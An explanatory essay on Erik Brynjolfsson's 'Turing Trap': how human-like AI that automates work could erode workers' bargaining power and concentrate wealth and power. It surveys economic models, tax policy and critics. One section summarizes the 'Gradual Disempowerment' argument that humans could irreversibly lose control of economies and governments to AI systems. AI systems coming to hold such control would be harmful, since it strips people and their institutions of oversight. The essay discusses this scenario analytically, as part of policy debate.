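# Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap": human-like AI, the replacement of labor and the concentration of power

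## The essay's argument: how human-like AI could cost workers their bargaining power

The Turing Trap is a hypothetical state of society in which machines do most of the work, a few people hold most of the wealth and power, and everyone else has no way to improve their position. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab at Stanford University, introduced the term in *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay for the journal *Dædalus*. The name refers to the Turing test, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950 and which a machine passes if nobody can tell its answers from a person's. Many AI researchers have since aimed to match human intelligence, and Brynjolfsson thinks that too much work on this goal puts workers at risk. He wants less of the AI that replaces what people already do and more of the AI that lets them do new things, without slowing AI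 down.

The worry predates the essay by about ten years. In *Race Against The Machine*, a summary of their 2011 book, Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2012) argued that fast technical progress was leaving many workers behind, and that people should race with machines instead of against them. They recommended new ways of organizing firms and better education. They could be fairly confident about this partnership because computers then lacked creativity and failed outside narrow domains, which left people strongest "exactly where computers are weak". That description of computers is long out of date. By 2022 Brynjolfsson was also asking for a change in the kind of AI that people build.

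### Imitation, automation and lost demand

Brynjolfsson uses "human-like AI" for AI that replicates human abilities. He avoids "human-level" because intelligence has many dimensions, and a 1970s pocket calculator multiplies better than any person. Automation means using a machine for a task that a person did before. Augmentation means using a machine to help people do more, or do things they could not do before. A machine is a substitute for a worker if it lowers the value of that worker's labor, and a complement if it raises that value. Bargaining power is the ability to secure a share of income, or a say in decisions, because others would lose something if one withdrew.

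Brynjolfsson moves quickly from imitating people to automating their tasks, and from there to a fall in demand for workers. Each of these can happen without the others. A designer may imitate people to understand the human mind, which Brynjolfsson counts among the benefits of human-like AI. A calculator automates arithmetic without resembling a person. And firms can automate tasks while demand for workers holds up. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) describe an economy in which machines take over old tasks while new, more complex tasks appear in which people have the advantage. Automation can make it cheaper and more profitable to create tasks that use human labor, though they see no guarantee that this effect is strong enough. In a related example from Brynjolfsson, jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers, but the number of pilots still grew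 because demand for air travel grew even more.

In *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, Bernardo Gonçalves (2025) objects to the use of Turing's name in "Turing Trap". He reads the test as a thought experiment in an argument with particular critics. Turing accepted chess as a first testbed for machine intelligence, and turned to conversation because the critics dismissed chess and demanded mastery of language. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, never thought of running the test in practice, although current language models can pass it. Machines that imitate workers are also much older than Turing. Nineteenth-century knitting frames made cloth that ordinary people could not tell from handmade cloth, and many textile workers lost their livelihoods as a result.

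This reading of Turing is persuasive, but Brynjolfsson mostly objects to what later researchers made of the test. Gonçalves concedes a good deal on that point, since McCarthy and Minsky did follow Turing in defining the AI problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. The knitting frame is also an example of the process that worries Brynjolfsson.

Gonçalves's stronger objection concerns Amazon. Brynjolfsson cites the company as a model of augmentation because Jeff Bezos reinvented the bookstore instead of just replacing its cashiers with robots. Gonçalves asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power, and whether the machines in a warehouse augment the workers or the workers augment the machines. Brynjolfsson describes Amazon as augmenting the way customers find, assess and buy books, but a technology can do that and still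 make staff easier to replace. Augmentation therefore protects workers only where it makes their own contribution more valuable, and finding out whether it does requires looking at the particular workplace.

### From substitution to a trap

If firms can buy machines that are good substitutes for their workers, wages for that work fall, and more of the gains go to the machines' owners, inventors and designers. Labor productivity, or output per hour worked, rises, and it grows without limit as the hours needed for a given output approach zero. Brynjolfsson stresses that no economic law ensures that everyone will share in this growth.

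A government could still spread the proceeds widely, including to people whose labor is no longer needed. But their incomes would depend on the decisions of whoever controls the technology, and they would have little power to resist a later change that left them with little or nothing. The people who control the technology can also turn economic power into political power, and so influence the rules for dividing society's income. Brynjolfsson describes the result as an equilibrium in which "those without power have no way to improve their outcomes".

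The last step makes this a trap and not only a rise in inequality. Workers in very unequal societies have often won concessions by striking or quitting, because employers and governments needed them back. In the Turing Trap, people lose their income and their means of recovering it at the same time. A country where machines do all the work and the owners pay everyone a comfortable dividend would be more equal than one where wages are miserable but the ports stop when the dockers walk out. The first country's citizens would also be much closer to the trap, because they would have no labor to withhold if the owners cut the dividend.

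Citizens of the second country might still be able to vote, and they would greatly outnumber the owners. Brynjolfsson says little about this, relying mostly on a remark attributed to the US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis that a country can have democracy or highly concentrated wealth but not both. He gives much more detail on how workers lose power inside the firm.

### Who owns the know-how

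The argument about bargaining power starts with where knowledge is held. For most of history, what the economist Simon Kuznets called "useful knowledge" was in people's heads. No one person could know everything even a medium-sized business needs, so firms had to spread both knowledge and decisions among many people. Friedrich Hayek had argued from the same fact against central planning in 1945, saying that a planner could never collect all the local, momentary and half-conscious knowledge that good decisions depend on.

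The knowledge in a person's head is also inalienable, because nobody else can know all of it and the law provides no way to transfer its ownership. Once someone has codified it in a database or a trained model, a firm can own it, copy it and combine it with the knowledge of thousands of other people.

To explain why this affects pay, Brynjolfsson draws on the theory of incomplete contracts, which Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed between 1986 and 1990. No contract can cover every event, so when something unforeseen happens, the owner of an asset decides what to do with it and can threaten to withhold it. Whoever controls an asset essential to production can therefore get a higher income and a say in decisions. The original theory dealt with property such as machines and buildings. Brynjolfsson extended it to knowledge in *Information Assets, Technology and Organization*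 (1994).

Suppose a technician and a firm can earn a surplus of 100 dollars together, and each gets what it could earn alone plus half of whatever more they earn by working together. If the firm owns the tools and only the technician knows how to use them, neither can earn anything alone, so each gets 50 dollars. If the firm then acquires a software copy of the technician's know-how, with which it can earn 80 dollars alone, working together adds only 20 dollars, and the technician's share falls to 10.

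| Who controls what | Technician alone | Firm alone | Technician gets | Firm gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technician has the know-how and owns the tools | $40 | $0 | $70 | $30 |
| Technician has the know-how, firm owns the tools | $0 | $0 | $50 | $50 |
| Firm owns the tools and an imperfect copy of the know-how | $0 | $80 | $10 | $90 |
| Firm owns the tools and a perfect copy | $0 | $100 | $0 | $100 |

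The surplus is 100 dollars in every row and nobody's productivity has changed, but the technician's share has fallen from 70 dollars to nothing. A different rule for splitting the gains would change the numbers but not the direction. The example leaves out rival employers. An employer without the software would still pay for the technician's skill, so the result depends heavily on how many firms have the software.

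Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, build a fuller model of the same idea, in which a headquarters deals with local managers, such as those who run a chain's cafés. Before any money comes in, each side decides how much effort to invest. A manager who owns her store and ovens has good reason to study the neighborhood's tastes, because that knowledge would earn her something even if she fell out with the chain. If the chain owns the store, her knowledge would earn her nothing after a split, so she invests less. As long as her knowledge stays in her head, the two sides together earn more when she owns the store.

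AI can overturn this result by making her knowledge transferable. In the version with two managers, central ownership is then guaranteed to produce more in total if λ > 1 + 3α. Here λ is the factor by which directing the stores jointly multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α is the fraction of her return with headquarters, before any gain from joint direction, that she could get on her own. If α is 0.2, any λ above 1.6 is enough.

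The second argument on Hayek's side was that no single mind could process all the information even if it arrived. For a chain with N managers whose headquarters can process information from only K of their stores, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N+1)/(N−1)). Better AI raises K, which lowers the threshold for λ. With 100 stores and the same α, the threshold is about 2.4 when headquarters can handle 50 stores and about 1.2 when it can handle all of them.

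The 2025 model is gloomier than the 2022 essay. In the essay, Brynjolfsson blamed skewed incentives among researchers, firms and governments, which policy might correct. In the model, power moves to the center even without any distortion, because central control is more productive. As early evidence, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe Mrs. Fields Cookies, whose headquarters in the 1980s used software to tell each store when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. They also report that the four largest firms' share of US retailing rose from under 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent today. Most of this happened before the AI they have in mind existed, and retail chains can grow for many other reasons, so it is weak support for the AI part of their argument.

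In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, Avi Goldfarb replies that AI can also move knowledge from the center to local operators. In a franchise, much of the skill that is hard to put into words sits at headquarters, in marketing and supply chains, while a manual already spells out the local work. With powerful AI, a restaurant owner could forecast demand and manage stock without the chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for this, but expect the center to keep its advantage where local decisions depend heavily on one another. In the table's terms, Goldfarb describes a rise in what the technician could earn alone. That seems a real possibility for people who can set up on their own, provided that access to AI stays cheap and its developers keep competing, but it helps an employee less if their main asset was a skill that anyone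 can now copy.

### When a state no longer needs its citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) consider whether votes would still protect workers in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which argues that people could lose control of their economies, cultures and governments without any sudden takeover by AI. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because of elections and partly because they need citizens as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police, and those people can refuse orders. If AI systems did this work and taxes on AI profits paid for it, elections might continue, but a government would lose much less by ignoring the public.

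Their main precedent is the "rentier state", a government that gets much of its revenue from sources such as oil and so depends less on taxing its people. Such states tend to be less responsive to their citizens. But Norway stayed democratic after it found oil, so the effect may depend heavily on the institutions a country has when the money arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues also explain why redistribution might fail. If citizens live on payments from the state, the state gains leverage over people who have lost their economic leverage over it. Protecting them then depends on politics instead of the economy, and politics is subject to the same pressures. They conclude that the loss of human influence could become "effectively irreversible".

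They go well beyond Brynjolfsson, whose trap still leaves some people better off. They think that competition could push even owners and politicians to hand their decisions to AI systems, since those who insisted on careful human oversight would fall behind. They also describe how wages could rise for a while as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. If so, good wages today are little reassurance, and the theory will be hard to test until rather late. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes this and similar scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue without interruption. The bargaining problem inside a firm requires much less progress, since it begins as soon as the firm has a usable copy of what its workers know.

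Brynjolfsson distrusts promises of later compensation partly because of what happened with free trade. Economists long recommended that countries first maximize their wealth through free trade and then compensate the workers and regions that lost out. In his account, the winners gained power and reneged on the compensation, which left many workers worse off and fed a populist backlash that ended in tariffs. He expects the same result from a plan to automate first and share the proceeds later, because it would depend on the generosity of people whose power had just grown.

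The analogy with trade works well as a warning about the order of events, but it also weakens the idea of a trap. The losers from trade did not get their compensation, yet they still had enough political power to bring back tariffs. Automation would have to take away that power too for workers to be trapped, so the idea of a Turing Trap depends heavily on the argument about the state.

### Ancient Greece and the value of new tasks

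Brynjolfsson also claims that augmentation produces larger total gains than automation, so society would not have to choose between more wealth and a fairer division of it. He asks the reader to imagine that Daedalus, the craftsman of Greek legend, had built machines 3,500 years ago that did every job of the time, from herding sheep and weaving tunics to burning incense and chanting for the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free goods, but their health and living standards would still have been far below ours. Most of the value that economies have created since then came from goods and services that did not exist in the ancient world.

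He adds that median wages have risen more than tenfold since 1820 and that 60 percent of people now work in occupations that did not exist in 1940. His evidence for the wage claim covers only a British building laborer, whose wage rose from 16 times the subsistence level in 1820 to 167 times in 2000. Neither figure separates the effect of augmentation from that of automation. Employers did both over those two centuries, and a new occupation can grow because automation freed people to take it.

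A bigger weakness of the thought experiment is that it does not show that people have to be the ones who make new kinds of goods, only that such goods are worth more than cheaper versions of old ones. The machines take over every job except that of Daedalus, who was an inventor. If they could also invent, they might develop medicines and engines and then do the work that these created, and an economy that had automated everything would not be limited to clay pots.

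In 2022 it was reasonable to set aside the possibility that AI would do new tasks as well as old ones. Three years later, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig assumed an AI that could do all human cognitive work, and Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI to compete for new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo's optimistic case depends on people keeping an advantage in those tasks. If people lose it, Brynjolfsson's claim that augmentation creates more value than automation no longer holds, and his fear about bargaining power becomes more serious, because displaced workers would have no new work to move into.

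## Why researchers, firms and tax law may favor automation, and what the essay recommends

Brynjolfsson argues that markets left to themselves produce too much automation, and too little augmentation, for society as a whole. This is a stronger claim than that automation hurts some people, which is true of many worthwhile changes. Suppose a machine saves a firm $10,000 a year, and the worker it replaces ends up in a job that pays $8,000 less. Total income has risen by $2,000, so the firm could fully compensate the worker and still come out ahead. If the layoff also costs other people in the town $5,000, the machine makes society $3,000 poorer, but the firm will still buy it because it bears none of those losses.

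Economists often trust firms with such choices because of the first welfare theorem, which states that, under certain conditions, a market reaches an outcome in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. Brynjolfsson gives two reasons why the theorem does not cover AI. It does not hold when innovations change what the economy can produce, and AI is an innovation that leads to many others. It also fails when there are externalities, which are harms or benefits to people who had no part in a decision. His examples are the alcoholism, crime and opioid abuse that often follow when a place loses its jobs, and the political power that comes with concentrated wealth.

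Inventors usually capture only part of the value of their inventions, so markets may produce too little innovation of every kind, including automation. Brynjolfsson's point about innovation therefore implies a bias toward automation only if augmenting inventions benefit outsiders more than automating ones do. That is plausible for entirely new products, which rivals can copy, but he does not try to measure it. His point about externalities does imply a bias toward automation, though he does not estimate their size either.

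### A model of excess layoffs

In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) attribute excess automation to a different externality, the loss of customers. In their model, identical firms sell to the same market, and workers spend part of their wages in it. Suppose a task costs a firm $100 in wages but only $70 with AI, a saving of $30. The displaced worker recovers $20 of the lost wage from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining $80 on the industry's products, so the industry loses $40 in sales.

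If there are ten firms, they share that loss evenly, and the one that laid off the worker bears only $4 of it. Since it saves $30, it gains $26 overall, while its nine rivals together lose $36. But the rivals face the same choice, and once all ten firms have automated a task, each has saved $30 and lost $40. A firm that doesn't automate still loses sales because of the others' layoffs, but saves nothing. So every firm automates, even if all of them can foresee that they will end up worse off.

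If automating a task saves a firm *s* and the lost demand ℓ is spread evenly over *N* firms, the firm gains whenever *s* > ℓ/*N*, but the firms gain jointly only if *s* > ℓ. In the fuller version, the difficulty of automating rises at a rate *k* as a firm automates more. Each firm then automates a share (*s* − ℓ/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the share that maximizes combined profit is (*s* − ℓ)/*k*. The gap, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, grows with the number of firms and is zero for a monopolist. More productive AI widens the gap because each firm hopes to take market share from the others, but these gains cancel out across firms.

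Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*). In the example this is $36, which turns the firm's gain of $26 into a loss of $10, the same as the loss to the industry. A tax on profits would not change the firm's choice in their model, since a firm that keeps 80 percent of its profit still prefers the option with the higher profit. A universal basic income would raise living standards but would not change the choice either. Retraining helps, because workers who find good new jobs keep spending. If displaced workers earned more than before, firms would automate too little, and the right policy would be a subsidy.

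The model has one industry and one period, and in its basic form neither the owners' profits nor the firms' payments for AI come back as spending. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. The $70 that a firm pays for AI is income for suppliers and their employees, who also buy things. Falk and Tsoukalas consider spending by the firms' owners, which narrows the gap, but with the numbers above, owners would have to spend more than the whole saving to close it. Their analysis still leaves out spending by AI suppliers and the central bank's ability to cut interest rates when spending falls. They expect the problem to be larger with more industries, because layoffs in one would reduce sales in all the others. They also concede that their welfare measure leaves out the benefit of lower prices to consumers.

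In March 2026 they wrote that falling wages and new competitors cannot eliminate the excess, but in the November revision they say only that these forces do not necessarily eliminate it. They do not claim that the trap has already closed, because layoffs have not been large enough. If it does, profits should fall while firms cut staff, especially in industries with many small competitors.

This gives some support to the claim that automation is excessive, but not to the Turing Trap itself. Brynjolfsson worries about concentration, with the owners benefiting and gaining power over everyone else. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the owners lose too, and competition makes matters worse.

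### Researchers and managers

Brynjolfsson blames technologists, businesspeople and policy-makers for tilting the economy toward automation. He thinks technologists try to imitate people partly because philosophers kept listing things that no computer would ever do, such as playing chess, translating or climbing stairs, and researchers kept trying to prove them wrong. Copying people is also convenient for a professor who needs a project for a graduate student, because a task that people can do must be possible and is probably useful, while a task that neither people nor machines have ever done offers no such assurance.

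He considers this a poor choice even on technical grounds. Machines can often surpass people at unfamiliar tasks, such as etching millions of transistors onto silicon, more easily than they can match people at things humans evolved to do, such as comforting a baby.

Managers also have practical reasons to favor automation. The simplest way to use a new machine is to swap it into an existing task and leave the rest of the business unchanged. A manager can then run a simple test and measure the savings. Labor is the largest cost at almost every company, and cutting costs takes only coordination inside the firm, whereas a firm with a new product has to find customers. Many investors also like "scalable" businesses, which often means businesses that can grow without hiring.

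Brynjolfsson's example of robot cashiers, which he contrasts with Amazon, fits this pattern. He thinks they would have cut a bookstore's costs only a little. He also says that automating an entire job is very hard. In a 2018 study of 950 occupations, he and two colleagues found that machine learning could do some of the tasks in most occupations but could not do every task in any of them. That study predates today's language models, so it is weak evidence about what managers can automate now.

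The Amazon example also complicates Brynjolfsson's argument, because Amazon made a great deal of money from augmentation. In a 2022 conversation at the Brookings Institution, he likewise said that augmentation had been very profitable for companies that do it well. If managers are overlooking profitable opportunities, competition may correct their mistake, and better advice might be enough. Justifying taxes or subsidies requires a further argument that augmentation is worth more to society than to the firm that pays for it.

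### Does tax law favor machines?

The third group, policy-makers, taxes labor more heavily than capital. Brynjolfsson notes that the top US federal rates on the two were equal in 1986, but by 2021 the rates were 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. Owners of capital can also put off the tax until they sell, and their heirs never pay tax on gains made before they inherited.

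Those two rates still apply, but comparing them directly overstates the difference because corporate profits are first taxed at 21 percent. A dollar of profit leaves 79 cents after that tax and about 63 cents after the capital gains tax, about the same as a dollar of wages taxed at the top rate. Capital's advantage comes mainly from the delays and exemptions, generous write-offs for equipment, and payroll taxes, which apply only to labor.

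Brynjolfsson illustrates the tax bias with two ventures that each use AI to make $1 billion in profit, one with a thousand workers and the other with none. Both may owe the same corporate tax, but the first also pays payroll taxes and its workers pay income tax, so the government collects much more from it. The example shows that governments lose revenue when profits no longer require workers. However, the first venture also produces more. If its workers earn $100,000 each, it creates $1.1 billion of income, compared with $1 billion for the second, so the example does not show that a firm saves tax by replacing a worker.

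A fairer comparison keeps the work and its price the same. Suppose a firm can hire a clerk for $60,000 a year or license software that does the same job for $60,000. It can deduct either cost from its taxable profit, so the corporate tax favors neither. But the firm also owes 7.65 percent in payroll tax on the clerk's salary, or $4,590, so it picks the software. To match the software's price, the clerk would have to accept a salary of about $55,700, and would then owe income tax and the same rate of payroll tax on it. The bias in this case is fairly small, and smaller still if one counts the payroll taxes that the software company paid on its programmers' wages, which are part of the price.

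For equipment that lasts several years, the timing of the deduction also matters. If a firm buys a $300,000 machine that lasts five years and deducts the full price immediately, it saves $63,000 in tax. If it has to spread the deduction evenly over the five years, it saves $12,600 a year, which at 8 percent interest is worth about $54,300 today. The immediate deduction is therefore worth about $8,700 more, or almost 3 percent of the machine's price.

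The 2025 US tax law made this full write-off permanent for most equipment. It had dropped to 80 percent in 2023 and 60 percent in 2024, and was due to disappear in 2027. The change arguably gives machines the same treatment as wages, which firms have always deducted when they pay them. It also ends the slower write-offs for machines that had partly offset the payroll tax on workers. A firm that borrows to buy a machine can usually deduct the interest as well, which further favors machines over workers.

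The most prominent estimates of the overall bias come from Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, who in 2020 put the effective tax rate at 25.5 percent or more on US labor and about 5 percent on software and equipment. They calculated that replacing the tax system of the 2010s with the best one in their model would raise employment by about 4 percent and the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers, by about 0.8 percentage points. No country has tested these results. The MIT Stone Center (2026), in *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI*, gives 25.5 and 5 percent as the current rates, but these match the 2020 figures and may not yet reflect the 2025 law.

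The gap is much wider than in the clerk example because the labor figure includes income tax. The more of that tax workers can pass on to employers by demanding higher pay, the more it discourages hiring.

By contrast, Christophe Chamley and Kenneth Judd argued in the mid-1980s that capital should be taxed less than labor, and in the long run perhaps not at all, because a tax on the return to saving compounds. At a 5 percent return, a dollar grows to $4.32 in thirty years. A 30 percent tax on the return cuts that to $2.81, which is 35 percent less, compared with a difference of 1.4 percent after one year. Such a tax discourages investment, and workers earn less when they have less capital to work with.

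Brynjolfsson replies that widely shared prosperity benefits everyone, which could justify taxing wages less than capital. This is a legitimate reason to depart from the theory, but it works only if the benefits outweigh the lost investment, and he estimates neither. His own account of substitution suggests a better reply. The theory assumes that more capital raises wages, which may not be true if the capital does the workers' jobs.

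### What Brynjolfsson recommends

Brynjolfsson's main proposal is to tax income from labor and capital equally, or to favor wages, for instance by expanding the earned income tax credit, which tops up the earnings of low-paid American workers. At Brookings, he also suggested relying more on a value-added tax, which he thinks treats labor and capital more evenly.

Brynjolfsson would rather change prices slightly for everyone, as a carbon tax does, and let millions of managers make their own choices than have officials decide which technologies count as augmentation. Most technologies have elements of both automation and augmentation, and the classification can depend on which workers one considers. A tractor, for example, does the work of some farmhands but also creates a need for drivers.

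The tax that Falk and Tsoukalas propose runs into this problem, since someone would have to measure how much each firm has automated. They think a tax authority could estimate this from payroll records and purchases. But payroll records show only that a firm has fewer employees, not whether software replaced them or orders fell. A cut in payroll tax would reduce the saving from every layoff without requiring a definition of automation, although the government would have to raise the lost revenue elsewhere.

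The case for subsidizing training is stronger, because the externality is easy to identify. Suppose training a worker costs $10,000 and adds $15,000 to what the worker produces. If there is an even chance that the worker leaves for a competitor right after the course, the firm can expect only $7,500 back and will not pay for it, even though someone would get the $15,000 benefit in either case. Many workers lack the cash to pay for the training themselves and cannot borrow it. Brynjolfsson therefore wants governments to provide training or give firms incentives to do so. He expects the need to be large, citing an estimate that companies may have to spend nine dollars on intangible human capital for each dollar they spend on machine learning.

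Brynjolfsson would like technology to advance even faster, and none of his recommendations involves slowing AI down. He thinks the problem is that skills and institutions adapt too slowly.

US tax policy has since moved away from his advice. The MIT Stone Center reports that US policymakers have proposed taxes on AI developers and on companies that replace workers with AI, but the 2025 law made it cheaper to buy machines. The same law also opened federal Pell Grants, which help students from poorer families, to short job-training courses from July 2026. That is a step toward his training proposal, though it does little about employers' reluctance to train people who might leave.

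### Scoring people and AI together

Brynjolfsson also called for new benchmarks to replace the Turing test and "the mindset it embodies". At Brookings in November 2022, he said that engineers are very good at reaching any target they are given, and that too many of the targets involved imitating people. He hoped to publish augmentation metrics "within the next year or so".

*Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game* (Haupt and Brynjolfsson, 2025) proposed "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI system solve a task together. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's project page, *AI should not be an imitation game*, the organizers decide who takes part and with what training, what the person and the system can each see and do, and how to score the result. They then record performance as *Y* = *f*(*K*, *L*), where *K* is the computing budget and *L* is the minutes of human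 time. Testing the person alone, the AI alone and the two together shows how much each adds to the other.

The amount an AI system adds to a person's score can be very different from the amount the person adds to the system's. Suppose a lawyer scores 60 alone. With an AI system that scores 85 alone, the lawyer reaches 87. With a second system, which scores 50 alone, the lawyer reaches 82. The first system improves the lawyer's score more, but the lawyer adds only 2 points to that system's own score, compared with 32 points for the second. The lawyer therefore has far more bargaining power with the second system. A leaderboard that ranked systems by team score would still put the first one on top, and developers could move up it by building AI that gains little from a human partner. To serve Brynjolfsson's purposes, a leaderboard should reward the gain from additional human time, which the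 lab includes among the figures that evaluators should report.

Studies with people are also slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and many machine-learning teams have little experience running them. As of November 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab still listed its own centaur evaluations as in preparation. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) urge AI researchers to make the same shift in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, and *UpBench* (2025), a benchmark for AI agents on real labor-market tasks, discusses it. But this support among researchers has not yet changed how the field as a whole measures progress.

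Unger and Narayanan (2026), in *Steering AI Beyond Automation*, want to change what researchers build as well as what they measure. Gabriel Unger is an economist at Brynjolfsson's lab, and Arvind Narayanan co-writes the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*. They blame the bias toward automation partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. They also identify technical problems that matter more for collaboration than for replacement. One is speed, since people cannot really work with a partner who takes twenty minutes to answer every question. Another is building "white-box" agents, which show their sources, assumptions and intermediate steps so that a person can step in partway.

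Unger and Narayanan illustrate the second problem by imagining a world without open-source software, in which AI learned to produce finished programs but not readable code. They think this AI would have replaced programmers, who could not check or change its work, instead of making them more capable. Coding agents turned out differently because public archives record each step people take in writing software. Law, medicine and many sciences have no comparable archives, so someone would have to create them.

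A step-by-step record of how a lawyer works is also what a firm would need to replace the lawyer. Unger and Narayanan acknowledge that companies already collect such records, often to automate the work, and they mention Meta's study of its own employees. Their agenda would make AI easier to work with, but it would also turn more of what workers know into something their employers can own. Whether that helps the workers depends on who controls the records, which better design cannot settle.

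## Objections: automation can help workers, and the trap may be unavoidable

Brynjolfsson bases his remedies on the assumption that AI built to copy people is usually worse for workers than AI built to extend what they can do. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb doubt this in *The Turing Transformation* (2023). They argue that a machine that replaces one person's skill can help many more people who lack it, so the effect on workers depends mostly on whose tasks AI takes over.

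One of their examples is the London taxi. Since 1865, drivers have had to pass a test on the city's streets called the Knowledge, which takes most three to four years of study. Digital maps now give the same skill to anyone with a phone. Brynjolfsson warns about this kind of automation, and taxi drivers' pay has fallen. But the maps, together with apps that match drivers to passengers, let almost anyone with a car do the job. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and by 2023 more than ten times as many people drove for Uber alone.

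### A model in which automation raises pay

Agrawal and colleagues describe a job made of two tasks that are only useful together, such as navigating and driving. Navigating takes a scarce skill, while almost anyone can drive. Each worker has two hours, and a skilled worker who spends an hour on each task makes one unit of output. Unskilled workers are too slow at the skilled task to be worth hiring, so they work for themselves and earn *w* an hour. The ratio of all workers to skilled workers is α.

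Then an AI appears that can do the scarce task at a cost of *c* per unit of output. Firms no longer need the skill, so they can hire everyone for the common task. Splitting the job between a person and a machine loses a fraction β of the output, so an hour of work now produces 1 − β units, and the AI costs a fraction *c* of that. If firms have to compete for workers, they pay them whatever remains, and total wages in the industry are 2α(1 − β)(1 − *c*).

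Suppose *w* is 0.3, β is 0.4 and *c* is 0.25, and there are two unskilled workers for each skilled one, so α is 3. Before the AI, only the skilled worker had a job in the industry. Wages there were between 0.6, what that worker could earn elsewhere, and 1, everything the worker produced. With the AI, wages there reach 2.7, and every worker earns 0.45 an hour.

The jump to 2.7 somewhat overstates the benefit of automation, because the two unskilled workers were already earning 1.2 between them outside the industry. The table includes those earnings.

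| With α = 3 | Unskilled pay per hour | Skilled pay per hour | All workers' pay | Paid for AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 0.30 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 0 |
| AI costs 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| AI costs 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Workers as a group still gain, and the unskilled gain most. A skilled worker who had been getting the maximum of 0.50 an hour loses a tenth of it.

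All this requires some workers who lack the skill and can do the job only with the AI. If α is 1, everyone already has the skill, and total wages with the AI are 0.9, compared with the 1 that skilled workers could earn before. Agrawal and colleagues identify this case with the Turing Trap, and note that Daron Acemoglu had assumed it in the model they adapted. But with these numbers, workers as a group are better off with the AI if there is more than one unskilled worker for every three skilled ones.

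An AI can also lower pay even if no one buys it. When α is 1, a firm that could staff the AI at the outside wage of 0.3 an hour would keep 0.3 per worker. It would therefore pay its skilled workers at most 0.7 for doing the job the old way, although they still produce 1. These workers lose bargaining power in the same way as the technician whose employer has a copy of the technician's know-how.

The price of the AI matters even more. If its owner can charge 0.5 instead of 0.25, pay falls back to 0.3 an hour, as in the last row of the table. Unskilled workers then earn what they did at the start, skilled workers lose any premium they had, and the owner takes the whole gain. The optimistic result therefore holds only while competition among AI developers keeps prices down. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether AI companies will have enough market power to charge the higher price. This is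 a large gap in their reply, because Brynjolfsson's main fear is that the gains will go to whoever controls the technology.

The model also keeps the price of the product fixed while output rises from 1 to 3.6. If the extra output pushed that price down by a third, and the cost of the AI fell with it, pay would again drop to 0.3. Passengers would pay less for rides, but drivers would be no better off than before.

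Agrawal and colleagues think the optimistic case is common because AI tends to take over the skills of well-paid people. They cite Webb's analysis of machine-learning patents, in which the most frequent verbs, such as "predict", "detect" and "classify", also describe what high earners do at work. In medicine, the scarce skill is diagnosis. The United States had about 760,000 physicians and surgeons in 2021, but 3 million registered nurses. If an AI made the diagnosis, nurses might take on more of a doctor's work. But they would need permission, and it is far from clear that hospitals would pay them much more for following a machine's advice.

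Agrawal and colleagues also argue that a technology can augment people and still make incomes less equal. Personal computers came out of a research tradition aimed at augmenting people, and the internet did things that nobody could do before. Yet both mostly helped already well-educated people, while computers displaced bookkeepers and clerks in the middle of the pay scale.

This example is weaker than the taxi one, because many economists would describe what happened to the clerks as automation. Agrawal and colleagues admit this but say it supports their point, because the same technology can augment one person's work and automate another's. That seems right, but it also means we can't use the history of computers to determine whether automation or augmentation does more for equality.

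### Which technologies help workers?

Some of Brynjolfsson's closest allies now draw finer distinctions than his. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. They sort technologies into five kinds, mostly with examples from an electrician's job:

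- A powered cable stripper makes the electrician faster at an existing task. Pay may rise or fall, depending on what happens to prices.
- A lighter, faster model of the stripper improves the machine, and its effect on pay is just as uncertain.
- A robot that installs cable takes over the task and makes the electrician's expertise less valuable.
- Fiber-optic networks and automatic lighting create tasks that need new expertise.
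- A pulse oximeter, to take a medical example, lets a technician do what once required a blood sample, a laboratory, and a doctor or nurse to read the result. It spreads expertise, which helps the technician but may hurt the people who used to be needed.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider only one of the five categories unambiguously pro-worker, the creation of new tasks, which is much narrower than augmentation. Brynjolfsson's favorite example of augmentation, the bulldozer, lets a worker move more earth, but in their classification that alone does not guarantee higher pay.

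They reason that expertise earns money only if it is both useful and scarce. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but the guards typically earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, mainly because almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard within three days.

For the same reason, Acemoglu and colleagues do not count ride-hailing as pro-worker, although they agree that the new drivers vastly outnumber those who lost out. They accept much the same facts as Agrawal and colleagues but disagree about what to value. Ride-hailing looks like a success if the aim is to give poorer people more ways to earn a living, but much worse if the aim is to preserve bargaining power, because a driver whom any car owner can replace gains very little by refusing to work. Brynjolfsson's argument is mainly about bargaining power, so the taxi example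 answers it less well than it first seems to.

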